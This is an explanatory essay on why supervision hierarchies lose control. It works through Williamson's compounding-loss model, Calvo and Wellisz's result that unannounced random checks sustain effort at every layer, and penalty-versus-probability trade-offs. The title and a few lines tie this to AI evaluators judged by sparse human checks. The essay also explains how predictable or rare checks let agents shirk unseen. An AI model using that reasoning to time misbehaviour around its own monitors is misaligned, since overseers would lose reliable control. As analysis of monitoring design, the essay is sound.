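# Random unannounced supervision and the size limit of hierarchies, from firms to AI evaluators

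## Why each extra layer of supervision seems to cost control

In a hierarchy, each person answers to someone one level above, up to a single owner or chief. Most large firms, armies and government departments are organized this way. Economists have argued for decades about whether a hierarchy can keep growing. The older view is that it cannot, because the person at the top loses a little control at every level between her and the people who do the work, and these losses add up. In 1978, the economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the losses need not add up if subordinates cannot tell when someone is checking them. Their result concerns firms and public agencies, but it is also relevant to AI, since AI systems now judge the output of other AI systems and people can check only a small share of those judgments.

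Suppose the owner of a bicycle workshop employs five assemblers, the most she can supervise. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf everyone else works. The number of people one supervisor oversees is the span of control, written s, so her span is 5. Each level of the hierarchy is a layer, and n is the number of layers. The workshop has two, the owner and the assemblers. The owner wants effort from the assemblers, written a, which is the share of their paid time that they really work. An assembler who is paid for forty hours and works thirty-six has an effort of 0.9. He spends the other four hours shirking, a term economists also use for careless work.

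Suppose orders pick up. The owner's time and attention don't grow with them, so a sixth assembler would exceed her span. She hires supervisors to watch the assemblers instead. Five supervisors with five assemblers each make 25 assemblers and three layers. The supervisors are employees too and may shirk at supervising, so someone has to watch them in turn. For 125 assemblers, she needs 25 supervisors and five managers over them, which makes four layers including herself. In general, a firm with n layers and a span of s has s^(n−1) production workers at the bottom, so if the span is fixed, it can add many more of them only by adding a layer.

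A hierarchy needs fewer layers if each boss has a wider span, meaning more direct subordinates. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) give the example of a hundred workers, who need three layers if each boss handles ten people and four if each handles five. But a boss with a wider span has less time for each subordinate. According to Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, the span in most real organizations is between 4 and 10.

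Managers' pay does not stop a firm from growing. Goubko and Mishin credit Martin Beckmann with showing in 1960 that the total cost of managers rises roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, as long as spans do not get too narrow and pay does not climb too steeply from layer to layer. The bicycle firm has six managers (including the owner) for 25 assemblers, 31 for 125 and 156 for 625, so the ratio stays close to one manager for every four assemblers however many layers the firm has. If the cost per assembler stays the same, it gives the owner no reason to stop at any particular size.

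### Williamson's model

Oliver Williamson supplied the missing cost in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. At a single step down the hierarchy, this fraction is ā and the control loss is 1 − ā. If ā is 0.9, a tenth of what the owner wants is lost between her and her managers, a tenth of what remains is lost between the managers and the supervisors, and so on to the shop floor.

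The losses multiply because nobody lower down can restore what has already been lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give a two-step example. If 90% of the top boss's instructions reach the next boss intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the original. If the same share ā survives each step, the share that reaches the bottom of an n-layer firm is ā^(n−1), since n layers have n − 1 steps between them.

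Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey chapter, gives the model in its simplest form. There are s^(n−1) production workers, each of whom delivers the fraction ā^(n−1) of what he would deliver under perfect control, so output is

(ās)^(n−1).

The firm sells each unit at a price P, net of the cost of materials. A production worker earns a wage w₀, and the wage rises by a factor β, greater than 1, with each layer going up. Layer 1 is the owner, layer n is the shop floor, and layer i holds s^(i−1) people who each earn w₀β^(n−i). The owner chooses n to maximize revenue minus payroll:

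P(ās)^(n−1) − w₀ [β^(n−1) + sβ^(n−2) + … + s^(n−1)].

The terms in the square brackets form a geometric series that sums to (s^n − β^n)/(s − β). The usual solution drops β^n, which is tiny compared with s^n when the span is several times the wage factor. With s = 5, β = 1.5 and four layers, β^n is about 5 and s^n is 625. Payroll then becomes w₀s^n/(s − β).

Now treat n as if it could take any value, and ask where one more sliver of a layer adds as much to payroll as to revenue. Differentiating both terms with respect to n gives

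P(ās)^(n−1) ln(ās) = w₀ [s^n/(s − β)] ln s.

Dividing through by P, by s^(n−1) and by ln(ās) leaves

ā^(n−1) = (w₀/P) × s/(s − β) × ln s/ln(ās).

On the left is the share of the owner's intentions that reaches the shop floor, which shrinks as the firm gets taller. The first two factors on the right are the payroll per production worker, managers included, as a fraction of the price. The third factor is slightly above 1. It is there because a new layer multiplies payroll by s and output by only ās, so the owner does best to stop some way before the firm merely breaks even. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the best number of layers:

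n* = 1 + [ln(w₀/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(ās))] / ln ā.

The formula needs ās to be greater than 1. Otherwise a new layer would lose more through weaker control than it gained through extra workers, and the firm would have no reason to add one. The formula gives more layers when labour is cheap relative to the product and when the span is wide. As ā approaches 1, the best number of layers goes to infinity, which is Beckmann's case.

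In the bicycle example, suppose an assembler who did exactly what the owner wanted would bring in $3,000 a week after the cost of parts, and that he earns $900, so w₀/P is 0.3. The span is 5, and people in each layer earn one and a half times as much as those in the layer below. The formula gives about 8.4 layers if each step keeps 90% of control, and about 4.1 if each step keeps 80%. Real firms have whole layers, so the profits below are for whole numbers of layers. They are calculated from the full wage bill, keeping the β^n term, and count the owner's salary as a cost.

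| Layers | Assemblers | Weekly profit in $ thousands, ā = 0.9 | Weekly profit in $ thousands, ā = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 29 | 17 |
| 4 | 125 | 114 | 33 |
| 5 | 625 | 429 | −34 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 1,521 | −943 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 4,826 | −7,797 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 11,661 | −51,288 |
| 9 | 390,625 | 2,232 | −305,614 |

With a loss of 10% per step, the owner should stop at eight layers and 78,125 assemblers, even though only 48% of her intentions (0.9^7) reach the assemblers. A ninth layer would multiply her workforce by five but cut her profit by four fifths. With a loss of 20% per step, she should stop at four layers and 125 assemblers, which is 625 times fewer. A fifth layer would make her lose money.

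With a loss of 5% per step, the best firm in the model has seventeen layers and about 150 billion assemblers, many times the population of the Earth. (A real bicycle maker would flood its market long before reaching that size, but the model assumes a fixed price P.) Any loss at all gives a finite best size, but a limit larger than the world's population does not explain the size of any actual firm. For the model to explain real firm sizes, the loss at each step has to be fairly large. When Williamson put figures for 500 of the largest American firms into the model, the best number of layers was between four and seven.

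A supervisor with ten subordinates surely controls them less well than a supervisor with five, but the basic model allows the span to widen with no loss of control. If the bicycle owner could raise every span to ten and still keep 90% of control at each step, her best firm would have ten layers and a billion assemblers. In an extended version of the model, Williamson let ā fall as the span widens, using the form ā = exp(−ks²), where k is a constant. If k is such that a span of five keeps 90% of control, a span of ten keeps only about 66%, and the best firm with that span has three layers and a hundred assemblers. In this version larger firms have more layers and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects that this finding depends on the function Williamson chose.

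### Where the loss comes from

Everything so far assumes that ā is less than 1, but nothing in the model explains why it should be. Williamson took his explanation from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in the 1920s and 1930s had people pass stories and arguments along a chain, each retelling what the last had told. Bartlett reported that "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions" and that opinions and conclusions turned into their opposites, while the people in the chain felt that they had passed on everything that mattered. In one series, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last picture was recognizably a cat. A hierarchy passes instructions down and reports up through the same kind of chain.

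Williamson's second point concerned the person at the top. If she was already fully occupied before the firm grew, she can take in news of the new departments only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Her instructions to each part of the firm therefore become vaguer, and they must also pass through an extra layer. In Williamson's account, both effects would occur even if every subordinate fully shared the owner's aims, and subordinates with aims of their own would make matters worse. Williamson quoted a lecture in which another economist, Kenneth Boulding, warned that the heads of large and authoritarian organizations might be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

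Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote a 2014 article by Henry Roediger and colleagues, which found that virtually every experiment with Bartlett's method confirmed that errors grow with the number of links. It is harder to judge how far this applies to firms, because Bartlett's subjects had to rely on memory and had no reason to go back and ask. In a firm, an assembler can reread a work order, and a supervisor who is unsure can ask again. The experiments make it plausible that ā is below 1 in a firm, but they don't show whether it is 0.8 or 0.98, and the result of the arithmetic above depends almost entirely on that value.

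Some economists also doubted that the errors must compound. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up in proportion to the length of the chain and that effective monitoring could damp them. In their model, a firm can grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than its original. That seems right for a message that can travel by only one route, but it is less convincing for a firm whose owner can turn up on the shop floor and look at a bicycle, because she then has information that did not pass through the chain.

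Another cause is shirking, which Mookherjee lists among the possible sources of control loss while noting that it plays no part in Williamson's formal model. If a supervisor works only nine tenths of her week, she spends less time watching her assemblers, who notice and slacken, and each further layer can spread the slackness. From the outside, this loss would look just like Williamson's ā. Unlike garbled messages, though, shirking depends on the owner's decisions, because employees choose their effort in response to their pay, the number of supervisors and what happens to people who get caught. In that case ā is not a fixed fact about human communication, and it may depend on how well a firm arranges its supervision.

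Williamson assumed ā and the wage factor β, and Mookherjee describes much of the later research as an attempt to derive both from incentives of this kind. The test case is a firm where every message arrives intact and the only problem is that people would rather work less than they agreed to. It is far from obvious that such a firm must lose control with each added layer.

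## How unpredictable checks keep effort the same at every level

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modelled a firm whose only problem is shirking. They found that it can grow without limit if its employees cannot tell when they are being checked. If employees can tell, the firm's size may be limited.

### What one worker chooses

In Mookherjee's model, all employees are alike, whether they build bicycles or supervise. Each gets a benefit u(c) from pay c and bears a burden v(a) from effort a, the share of the week he works. The burden grows faster the closer he gets to a full week. An assembler brings in P if he works full time and Pa if he works a share a of the week. A supervisor brings in nothing himself, and his job is to find out how much other people work.

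A supervisor splits his working time equally among his subordinates. The check probability p is the chance that he learns how much a particular subordinate really worked, and it rises with the time he has for that subordinate. If K supervisors each work a share a of the week and have M subordinates between them, each subordinate gets aK/M of a week of supervision, so p = g(aK/M) for an increasing function g. Checks therefore become rarer when supervisors have more people to watch or slack themselves, which explains the control loss between layers.

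The pay rule gives employees the benefit of the doubt. The owner pays the full-time wage w unless a check shows that the employee worked less. If a check shows that he worked a share a of the week, he gets aw. His penalty F is therefore the pay for the hours he skipped, (1 − a)w, and he loses it only if a check catches him. He must choose his effort before he knows whether a check will come, so he picks the a that maximizes

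p·u(wa) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(a).

He may know p, but he must not know whether a check will come this week.

Suppose that employees care only about their average pay, so that u(c) = c, and that effort costs them a²/2. Count money in units of $300 a week, so that P = 10 is the $3,000 that an assembler could bring in at the bicycle workshop. The owner supervises m = 4 assemblers and gives each a quarter of her week, which makes p = 1/4, and she offers a full-time wage of w = 3.2, or $960. An assembler then faces these choices, among others:

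| Share of the week worked | Average pay | Cost of the effort | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.6 | 2.88 | 0.18 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 3.04 | 0.32 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.50 | 2.70 |

A little more effort raises his average pay at the rate pw and the burden of working at the rate a, so he does best at a = pw, which is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8 here. He takes the job if his best alternative is worth less than 2.72 to him.

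One check in this example reveals a whole week's work, but a single glance at a random moment would work as well if the owner withheld the entire wage from anyone she found idle. An assembler who works 80% of the time has a one-in-five chance of being idle when she looks, so his average loss is the same as before.

The four assemblers each bring in 8 and cost 3.04, so the owner's profit, π, is 4 × (8 − 3.04) = 19.84. She would make 10 by building bicycles alone.

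She cannot get much further by hiring more assemblers and watching them all herself. With m assemblers and the same wage, p is 1/m and each of them works 3.2/m of the week. Beyond the first four assemblers, total work stays at 3.2 full weeks, so her revenue stays at 32 while the wage bill rises. With eight assemblers her profit is 8.32, and with twelve she loses about 4. She could raise the wage to win back some effort, but Mookherjee shows that a firm with a single overseer has a size limit whatever it pays. As the number of workers grows, each worker's chance of being checked and effort both fall to zero, but she still has to pay everyone.

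### Copying the arrangement downwards

Calvo and Wellisz avoid this limit by having the owner repeat the same small arrangement at every layer. She keeps her four subordinates on a wage of 3.2 with a one-in-four chance of a check, but makes them supervisors. Her checks now show how much of the week each one spent supervising. A supervisor has the same tastes as an assembler and faces the same terms, so he also works 0.8 of the week.

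A supervisor who works only 0.8 of the week can spend a quarter of a week on each of 3.2 people, rather than four. His span is therefore a·m = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, an average that the firm can reach by giving some supervisors three subordinates and others four. Each subordinate then has a one-in-four chance of being checked and a wage of 3.2, so he also works 0.8 of the week. If he becomes a supervisor, he can watch 3.2 people in the same way, so the owner can add any number of layers.

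The argument starts at the top of the hierarchy because nobody's effort depends on what the people below them do. The owner's checks determine how hard the first layer works, which determines how likely the second layer is to be checked, and so on down to the bottom layer.

It remains to show that the owner gains from each new layer. Suppose she adds a bottom layer of M assemblers. The people who used to build bicycles now supervise them, and there are M/(am) of these people, since each has a span of am. Let W be the average pay per head, 3.04 in the example. The new assemblers bring in PaM and cost WM. The firm loses what the old assemblers used to make, which is Pa × M/(am), or PM/m. Their own pay does not change. The change in profit is

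PaM − PM/m − WM = (M/m) × [m(Pa − W) − P] = M(π − P)/m,

because m(Pa − W) is π, the profit of an owner who supervises m workers herself. If π is greater than P, every new layer adds to profit, and it adds more than the last one because M keeps growing. The condition means only that the owner does better by hiring a handful of people than by working alone.

The proof also requires each layer to be larger than the one above it, so the span am must be more than 1. This follows from the same condition. Dividing m(Pa − W) > P by P gives am > 1 + mW/P, and the right-hand side is more than 1 whenever wages are positive. In the example, the right-hand side is about 2.2 and the span is 3.2.

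With those numbers, an added assembler brings in 8, costs 3.04, and takes up 1/3.2 of the time of someone who used to make 8 himself, which loses another 2.5. That leaves 2.46 for the owner, which equals (19.84 − 10)/4. In the table below, the layers include the owner, headcounts are rounded, and money is in units of $300 a week.

| Layers | Assemblers | Profit | Profit per assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
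| 2 | 4 | 20 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 13 | 51 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 41 | 152 | 3.71 |
| 5 | 131 | 475 | 3.62 |
| 6 | 419 | 1,506 | 3.59 |
| 7 | 1,342 | 4,808 | 3.58 |

The profit per assembler falls at first, because each new layer adds supervisors who make nothing. But it never drops below 3.57, because the firm needs at most about 0.45 supervisors per assembler, however many layers it has. That limit is the sum of the series 1/3.2 + 1/3.2² + 1/3.2³ + …, which is 1/2.2.

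### Why the losses do not multiply

In Williamson's model, a firm that keeps 80% of control at each step does best with four layers and would lose money with five. In the firm above, people at every level also deliver only 80% of what they agreed to, yet the owner never has a reason to stop adding layers. An assembler in the seventh layer works 80% of the week, whereas compounding the loss over six steps, as Williamson does, would give 0.8^6, or 26%.

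In Williamson's firm, a supervisor who works only 0.8 of the week still has s subordinates, and his slackness passes down to them, so each new layer adds proportionally more to payroll than to output. In the Calvo and Wellisz model, the owner knows her supervisors will work 0.8 of the week and gives them fewer subordinates, so that each subordinate gets as much attention as she would give him herself. Payroll and output then grow by the same factor from layer to layer, close to 3.2 once the firm has several layers. The supervisors' shirking still costs her money, since she needs more of them than if they worked full time, but the cost is the same share of output at any size.

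In this model, each layer checks only the layer directly below it. The owner of the seven-layer firm supervises four people and checks, on average, one of them a week. Supervisors make the other checks, close to five hundred a week for a staff of about 1,950, and are themselves subject to checks from the layer above. If the owner tried to check the 1,342 assemblers herself while paying them the same wage, each would face a check with probability 1/1,342 and would work about six minutes of a forty-hour week. Her direct subordinates have reason to check carefully because she checks them, and supervisors at each lower layer have the same reason.

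The same feature makes the chain fragile. Holmstrom and Tirole's survey *The Theory of the Firm* (1987) points out that if one manager in the model fails to supervise, everyone below him shirks. If one of the owner's four direct subordinates stopped working, perhaps because he had found another job, a quarter of the firm would soon stop too. The proof rules this out by assuming that everyone responds to pay and checks in the same way. In a real firm some people won't, and the firm loses the most output when they are near the top.

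### Why identical people earn different pay

Paying everyone the same wage is enough to prove that the firm can grow, but it does not maximize the owner's profit. In the example, she would make more with five assemblers at a wage of 5 each. Each would be checked with probability 1/5 and work the full week, since pw is 1, and she would earn 5 × (10 − 5) = 25. The example uses four assemblers at 3.2 because this leaves some shirking at every level, which makes it easy to see that the shirking does not build up.

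Holmstrom and Tirole find the best arrangement for a simpler version in which an employee either works or shirks entirely. Avoiding the effort of work is worth g to him, and if a check catches him shirking he gets nothing. He works if the wage times the probability of a check, p, is at least g, so the lowest wage that keeps him working is g/p. If a supervisor with s subordinates checks each with probability 1/s, this wage is gs. Giving each supervisor more subordinates means fewer supervisors are needed, but it raises every subordinate's wage.

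If g = 1 and each production worker brings in 10, a supervisor with s workers, each paid s, leaves the firm s(10 − s) after their wages. This is greatest with five workers, each paid 5. Each supervisor and his team then bring in 25 before his own pay. By the same calculation, the best span one layer up is 12.5 supervisors per boss, each paid 12.5, and each boss and his group bring in 156.25 before the boss's pay. One layer above that, the best span and wage are both about 78.

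Pay rises with rank even though the job is equally hard at every level and the people are identical. A person higher up is responsible for more output, so it is worth hiring more people at that rank, although each one is then supervised less and needs a higher wage not to shirk. Calvo and Wellisz presented this explanation for pay differences between essentially identical employees as a second result of their paper. Williamson had taken those differences as given.

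The spans of 12.5 and 78 should not be taken literally, because they lie above the range of 4 to 10 that Goubko and Mishin report for most real organizations. Holmstrom and Tirole also find that the best size of firm in this version is either one person or infinity, depending on whether a worker's output is more than four times the cost of his effort. They call this result "not very satisfactory" and add that it is very sensitive to how the chance of a check depends on the span. In a real firm, a supervisor of 78 people would also answer their questions and settle their quarrels, tasks that the model leaves out. The model's prediction that pay rises with rank is easier to believe than its prediction about how fast spans widen.

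### When employees know that someone is watching

Calvo and Wellisz also considered the opposite case, in which employees know in advance when a supervisor will monitor them. An employee then has no reason to work at any other time, so the share of the week he works equals the share in which someone watches him.

An hour of work now takes an hour of watching. If the owner wants 125 assemblers to work 0.8 of the week each, she needs 100 full weeks of supervision. The supervisors also work only while watched, so she needs another 100 full weeks from the layer above them, and so on up to herself. She has only one week, so the assemblers together cannot do more than one week of work, however many layers of supervisors there are. At P = 10 the firm's revenue is at most 10, which she could earn by building bicycles herself without paying anyone.

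Unannounced checks make employees work even when nobody is watching. In the example, one week of the owner's time produces 3.2 weeks of work from her supervisors, each of those weeks produces 3.2 weeks in the next layer, and so on down the hierarchy. The quantity am is therefore both the span and the amount of work that one unit of supervision produces. With announced checks, am cannot exceed 1, so adding layers never gets more than one week of work from any layer for each week of the owner's time.

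This limit depends on supervisors watching one person at a time. A foreman on a gallery above the shop floor could watch ten assemblers at once and keep them all working. An hour of his time would yield ten hours of work even though everyone knew he was there, and the limit on the firm's size would disappear. The limit fits better where a supervisor has to follow one person's work closely, as when a partner reads an associate's contract. Calvo and Wellisz wrote only that loss of control "may" limit the firm if employees know when they are being monitored.

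Most workplaces probably lie between the two cases. An assembler may hear the supervisor coming and pick up a wrench in time. Mookherjee's account of the model doesn't include this case, but the example can be extended to cover it. Suppose that only a share r of checks comes as a surprise and that everyone is hard at work during the rest. An owner with m assemblers then catches a given shirker with probability r/m, and she must pay each assembler m/r to get a full week's work. Her profit is m(10 − m/r), which peaks at 25r when m = 5r. The firm can grow only if this is more than the 10 she would make alone, so more than 40% of checks must come as a surprise. Above that share the firm has no size limit, though its spans are narrower than with perfect secrecy. Below it, the owner is better off working alone. The 40% depends on the numbers chosen, but some such threshold exists for any P and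 any cost of effort. Surprise matters less when a supervisor inspects finished work, such as a wheel built yesterday, because the assembler cannot go back and build it differently.

### What the proof takes for granted

The result depends on four premises about checking, besides the secrecy of the timing:

- Each employee is observed independently. A check on one person reveals how much he worked, whatever his colleagues did, and his pay depends on nothing else.
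- Supervisors honestly tell the owner what they find, although a supervisor might prefer to take a bribe and keep quiet.
- The findings are correct. No check mistakes a hard worker for a shirker or the other way round, as a careless inspector might.
- The owner can withhold pay from anyone a check catches.

The first premise is easier to meet for some jobs than for others. If two assemblers build each bicycle together, a loose wheel does not show which of them was careless, so the owner must observe the work as well as the product. Holmstrom and Tirole expect firms to supervise most where each person's contribution would otherwise be hard to measure.

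It is also unclear how anyone can observe a supervisor's effort, since careful supervision and idle strolling may look much alike. According to the survey *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996), most studies have assumed that supervisory effort is observable, if imperfectly, and a model of pure supervision may then easily show no loss of control as the firm grows. Mookherjee describes two extensions that drop this assumption. In Datta's, the owner judges supervisors by checking the output of the production workers they supervise. In Tsumagari's, supervisors have overlapping territories and the owner compares their reports, so the firm grows wider instead of taller. In both, the firm can still grow without limit under reasonable conditions, so the 1978 result does not require the owner to observe supervisors' effort directly.

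Two further assumptions concern the firm itself. The owner must work a full week without anyone checking her, which is plausible because she keeps the profit. The firm's revenue must also depend only on how much the assemblers work, so supervisors matter only because they keep other people working. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, instead lets supervisors' effort affect output directly and again finds a size limit when nobody can be brought to work full time. Calvo and Wellisz therefore showed that shirking alone does not explain why a firm would stop growing, not that real firms keep the same control at every size. Williamson's garbled messages and anything else that supervisors do besides supervise remain possible explanations for a size limit.

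The fourth premise, about withholding pay, also limits how rare the checks can be. In the model, an employee can lose at most his wage, so the owner has to pay more to get the same effort from fewer checks. Holmstrom and Tirole note that if she could punish shirkers heavily enough, a tiny chance of a check would keep everyone working at almost no cost.

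## How rare checks can become when penalties are large

Suppose an assembler can save himself effort worth $10 by skipping the final tightening of a wheel. Call his gain from shirking b, the chance that someone checks the wheel p, and the amount he loses if a check catches him F. If he does the job properly, he gains and loses nothing. If he skips it, he gains b for certain and loses F with probability p, so on average he is better off by b − pF. He therefore does the job properly if

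pF ≥ b.

With b at $10, a penalty of $200 deters him as long as p is at least 5%. With a penalty of $10,000, 0.1% is enough. If the workshop builds a thousand wheels a week, the owner has to check fifty of them in the first case and one in the second. (Engineers who train AI evaluators can make a similar trade by giving the result of a rare check a larger weight.)

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to criminal law in *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 article reprinted as Becker (1974). He looked for the policy that costs society least, counting the harm from offences and the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, but a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from the offender to everyone else. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the state can halve the chance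 of conviction, double the fine, and have the same number of offences with a smaller police force. The state can keep repeating this, so the cheapest policy combines an enormous fine with a chance of conviction close to zero.

Real penalties are far smaller than that. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) gives the example of American income tax. In 1995, the authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar could therefore expect to lose about two cents. For audits alone to deter underpayment, people who were caught would have had to pay about $59 for each dollar they underpaid, but the usual figure was $1.20. Polinsky and Shavell think that governments could double many fines, check less often and deter just as many people. But they also discuss several reasons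 not to go to Becker's extreme.

### What keeps penalties down

One reason checks can't become arbitrarily rare is that nobody can pay more than he has. If the fine is less than a person's whole wealth, the authority can raise it and check less often while keeping the expected fine, pF, the same, so Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine takes everything. Once it does, fewer checks mean less deterrence. Deterring an assembler from a $10 temptation takes a check probability of at least 0.1% if he has $10,000 to lose, and at least 2% if he has $500.

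If the owner cannot check everyone with the required probability, spreading her checks evenly may achieve nothing. Suppose the most anyone can lose is $200 and she has time to check only 2.5% of wheels. Shirking then costs an assembler $5 on average and gains him $10, so they all shirk. She would do better to announce that she will check 5% of the wheels built by half of the assemblers and none of the others, since that half would work properly. Polinsky and Shavell credit this idea to Lando and Shavell, whose example was a tax office that audits people whose surnames begin with certain letters.

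The second reason is that most people dislike a small chance of a heavy loss more than losing the average amount for certain. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, were the first to prove that the best fine may then be below the maximum. Suppose an assembler has $10,000 and his satisfaction is the square root of his wealth, so it starts at 100. A certain loss of $10 lowers it by 0.05, a loss of $200 by about 1, and the loss of everything by 100. To make shirking as unattractive as a certain loss of $10, the owner needs a check probability of about 5% with the $200 fine, as before. With the $10,000 fine she needs only 0.05%, half of what pF ≥ b requires.

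Risk aversion can also count against rare checks. Someone who gains more than $10 from breaking the rule will still break it. Under the $10,000 fine he pays $5 on average, but the risk is as bad for him as losing $10 for certain. The other $5 of harm benefits nobody. Under the $200 fine he pays $9.95 on average, so almost all of his loss goes to someone else. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the government has to replace the missing revenue with taxes. If people dislike risk enough, these taxes exceed what the government saves by checking less.

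This argument applies only to people who pay fines. If everyone obeys the rule and no check is ever mistaken, nobody bears the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the maximum fine is again best. A firm that pays enough to keep all its employees working is in this position, so risk aversion alone gives it no reason to avoid rare checks and heavy penalties.

This changes when checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose all the assemblers are careful, but one check in a hundred wrongly condemns a sound wheel. The workshop builds 50,000 wheels a year. With checks on 5% of them, the owner wrongly fines someone $200 about 25 times a year, or $5,000 in total. With checks on 0.1%, she wrongly fines someone $10,000 about once every two years, which also averages $5,000 a year. Risk-averse assemblers would much rather face the small fines, and she would have to pay them more to work under the large one.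 Since the people who obey a rule usually far outnumber those who break it, Polinsky and Shavell conclude that sparing them this risk can lower the best fine substantially. Mistaken findings also weaken the incentive to be careful, because careful assemblers can be fined too.

Punishing every offence with the maximum penalty creates a different problem. A kidnapper who already faces the heaviest possible sentence risks no extra punishment by killing the only witness. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. In the workshop, an assembler who would lose everything for skipping the last tightening of a wheel may as well skip the brakes too, if the same check would reveal both. To give him a reason to stop at the smaller offence, the owner has to punish it less, and then she can deter it only by checking more often.

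Becker found that more harmful offences should usually carry both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham instead advised that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be", which is right if the chance of conviction is fixed and only the punishment can change. When the state can choose both, it has reason to spend more on catching murderers than on catching car thieves, and to punish murderers more.

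Finally, the people who impose penalties may refuse to impose extreme ones. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Eighteenth-century English law threatened death for many lesser crimes, but courts and officials seldom carried it out. In the workshop, suppose a supervisor reports only one in three of the shirkers he catches, because a report would ruin them. A $10,000 fine with a 0.1% chance of a check then costs a shirker $3.33 on average, which is less than his $10 gain. Polinsky and Shavell add that people who face heavier penalties may try harder to avoid detection. For both reasons, raising the official penalty beyond some point may reduce deterrence.

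### When a worker can lose only his wage

An employer usually cannot take an employee's savings, but she can withhold his pay. Holmstrom and Tirole's wage rule, in which a shirker whom a check catches loses his whole wage, is the condition pF ≥ b with the wage w as the penalty. Qian's model, as Mookherjee describes it, extends the rule to any agreed level of effort a. The gain from shirking is then v(a), the burden of that effort, and the condition becomes

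w ≥ v(a)/p.

Since p is 1/s, doubling the span of control doubles the required wage.

In the bicycle example, a full week of work costs an assembler effort worth $150, and he brings in $3,000. The table shows the lowest wage that keeps him working for the whole week.

| Span | Check probability | Lowest weekly wage | Left for the owner per assembler | Left for the owner in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
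| 5 | 20% | $750 | $2,250 | $11,250 |
| 10 | 10% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| 20 | 5% | $3,000 | $0 | $0 |

The owner does best with ten assemblers. At a check probability of 5%, the wage equals everything an assembler brings in. At 0.1%, which was enough when the fine was $10,000 and the temptation was $10, she would have to pay each assembler $150,000 a week. The limit on the penalty therefore rules out very rare checks in this firm, even if nobody minds risk and no check is mistaken.

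The number of people an owner can supervise also depends on how much pay a shirker loses. In the Calvo and Wellisz model, he loses only the pay for the hours he skipped, and keeping an assembler at work for the whole week then takes a wage of $300 times the span. If he lost the whole wage, the required wage would be half as much, so an owner paying $1,500 a week could supervise ten people instead of five.

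She also has to offer enough to attract workers. If assemblers would not come for less than $900, she can supervise up to six of them without paying extra to deter shirking. A firm that dismisses shirkers can check somewhat less often than the table shows. A dismissed assembler on $1,500 a week would lose that job's advantage over his next one for as long as he would have stayed, so his penalty is larger than one week's pay. How much larger depends on how soon he could find an equally good job.

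### Certainty against severity

In the condition pF ≥ b, doubling the chance of a check has the same effect as doubling the penalty. According to Becker, people with judicial experience commonly believed that the chance of punishment affected crime more than its severity did. In his theory, this is true only if offenders like risk. Risk-averse people respond more to a heavier penalty, as the square-root example shows.

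Becker cited two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Both found fewer offences where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. This is weak evidence for the judges' view, because researchers usually measured the chance of conviction by dividing convictions by recorded offences, and counts of recorded offences contain large errors. If the police in one state record a larger share of burglaries, that state will show more burglaries and a lower chance of conviction, even if burglars behave no differently. Sentence length does not have this problem, so the comparison may exaggerate the importance of certainty.

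The chance of being caught can also matter more than the size of the penalty for people who don't seek risk. Polinsky and Shavell point out that even a short time in prison may carry a heavy stigma, so the first months may hurt more than later ones. The same may be true at work, where being caught embarrasses a shirker whatever the fine. Suppose the embarrassment is as bad as losing $100 and the fine is $200. Doubling the chance of a check doubles his expected loss, but doubling the fine raises it by only two thirds, because his loss when caught goes from $300 to $500.

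Another weakness of very rare checks is that an assembler responds to the chance of a check that he believes in, and he may be unable to learn the real one. Suppose 25 assemblers build the thousand wheels a week, so each builds 40. With checks on 5% of wheels, each assembler faces about two checks a week and soon learns roughly how common they are. With checks on 0.1%, he faces about two a year and has a 14% chance of going a whole year without one. If the owner quietly halved the number of checks, he might not notice for years. She therefore has to persuade her assemblers of a figure that they cannot easily confirm from experience. If one of them thinks she checks one wheel in two thousand instead of one in a thousand, he expects to lose only $5 by skipping the final tightening, even with a $10,000 fine, and he will skip it.

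## Choosing when to inspect

If an owner checks every twentieth wheel that leaves the bench, an assembler who can count will tighten the twentieth wheel and skip the final tightening on the other nineteen, which saves him $190 worth of effort between checks. With a $200 penalty and $10 to gain from each skip, a 5% chance of a check on each wheel would be enough to deter him. But he compares his gain on each wheel with the chance that she checks that wheel, and under this schedule the chance is always 0 or 1. Announced checks fail in the Calvo and Wellisz hierarchy for the same reason.

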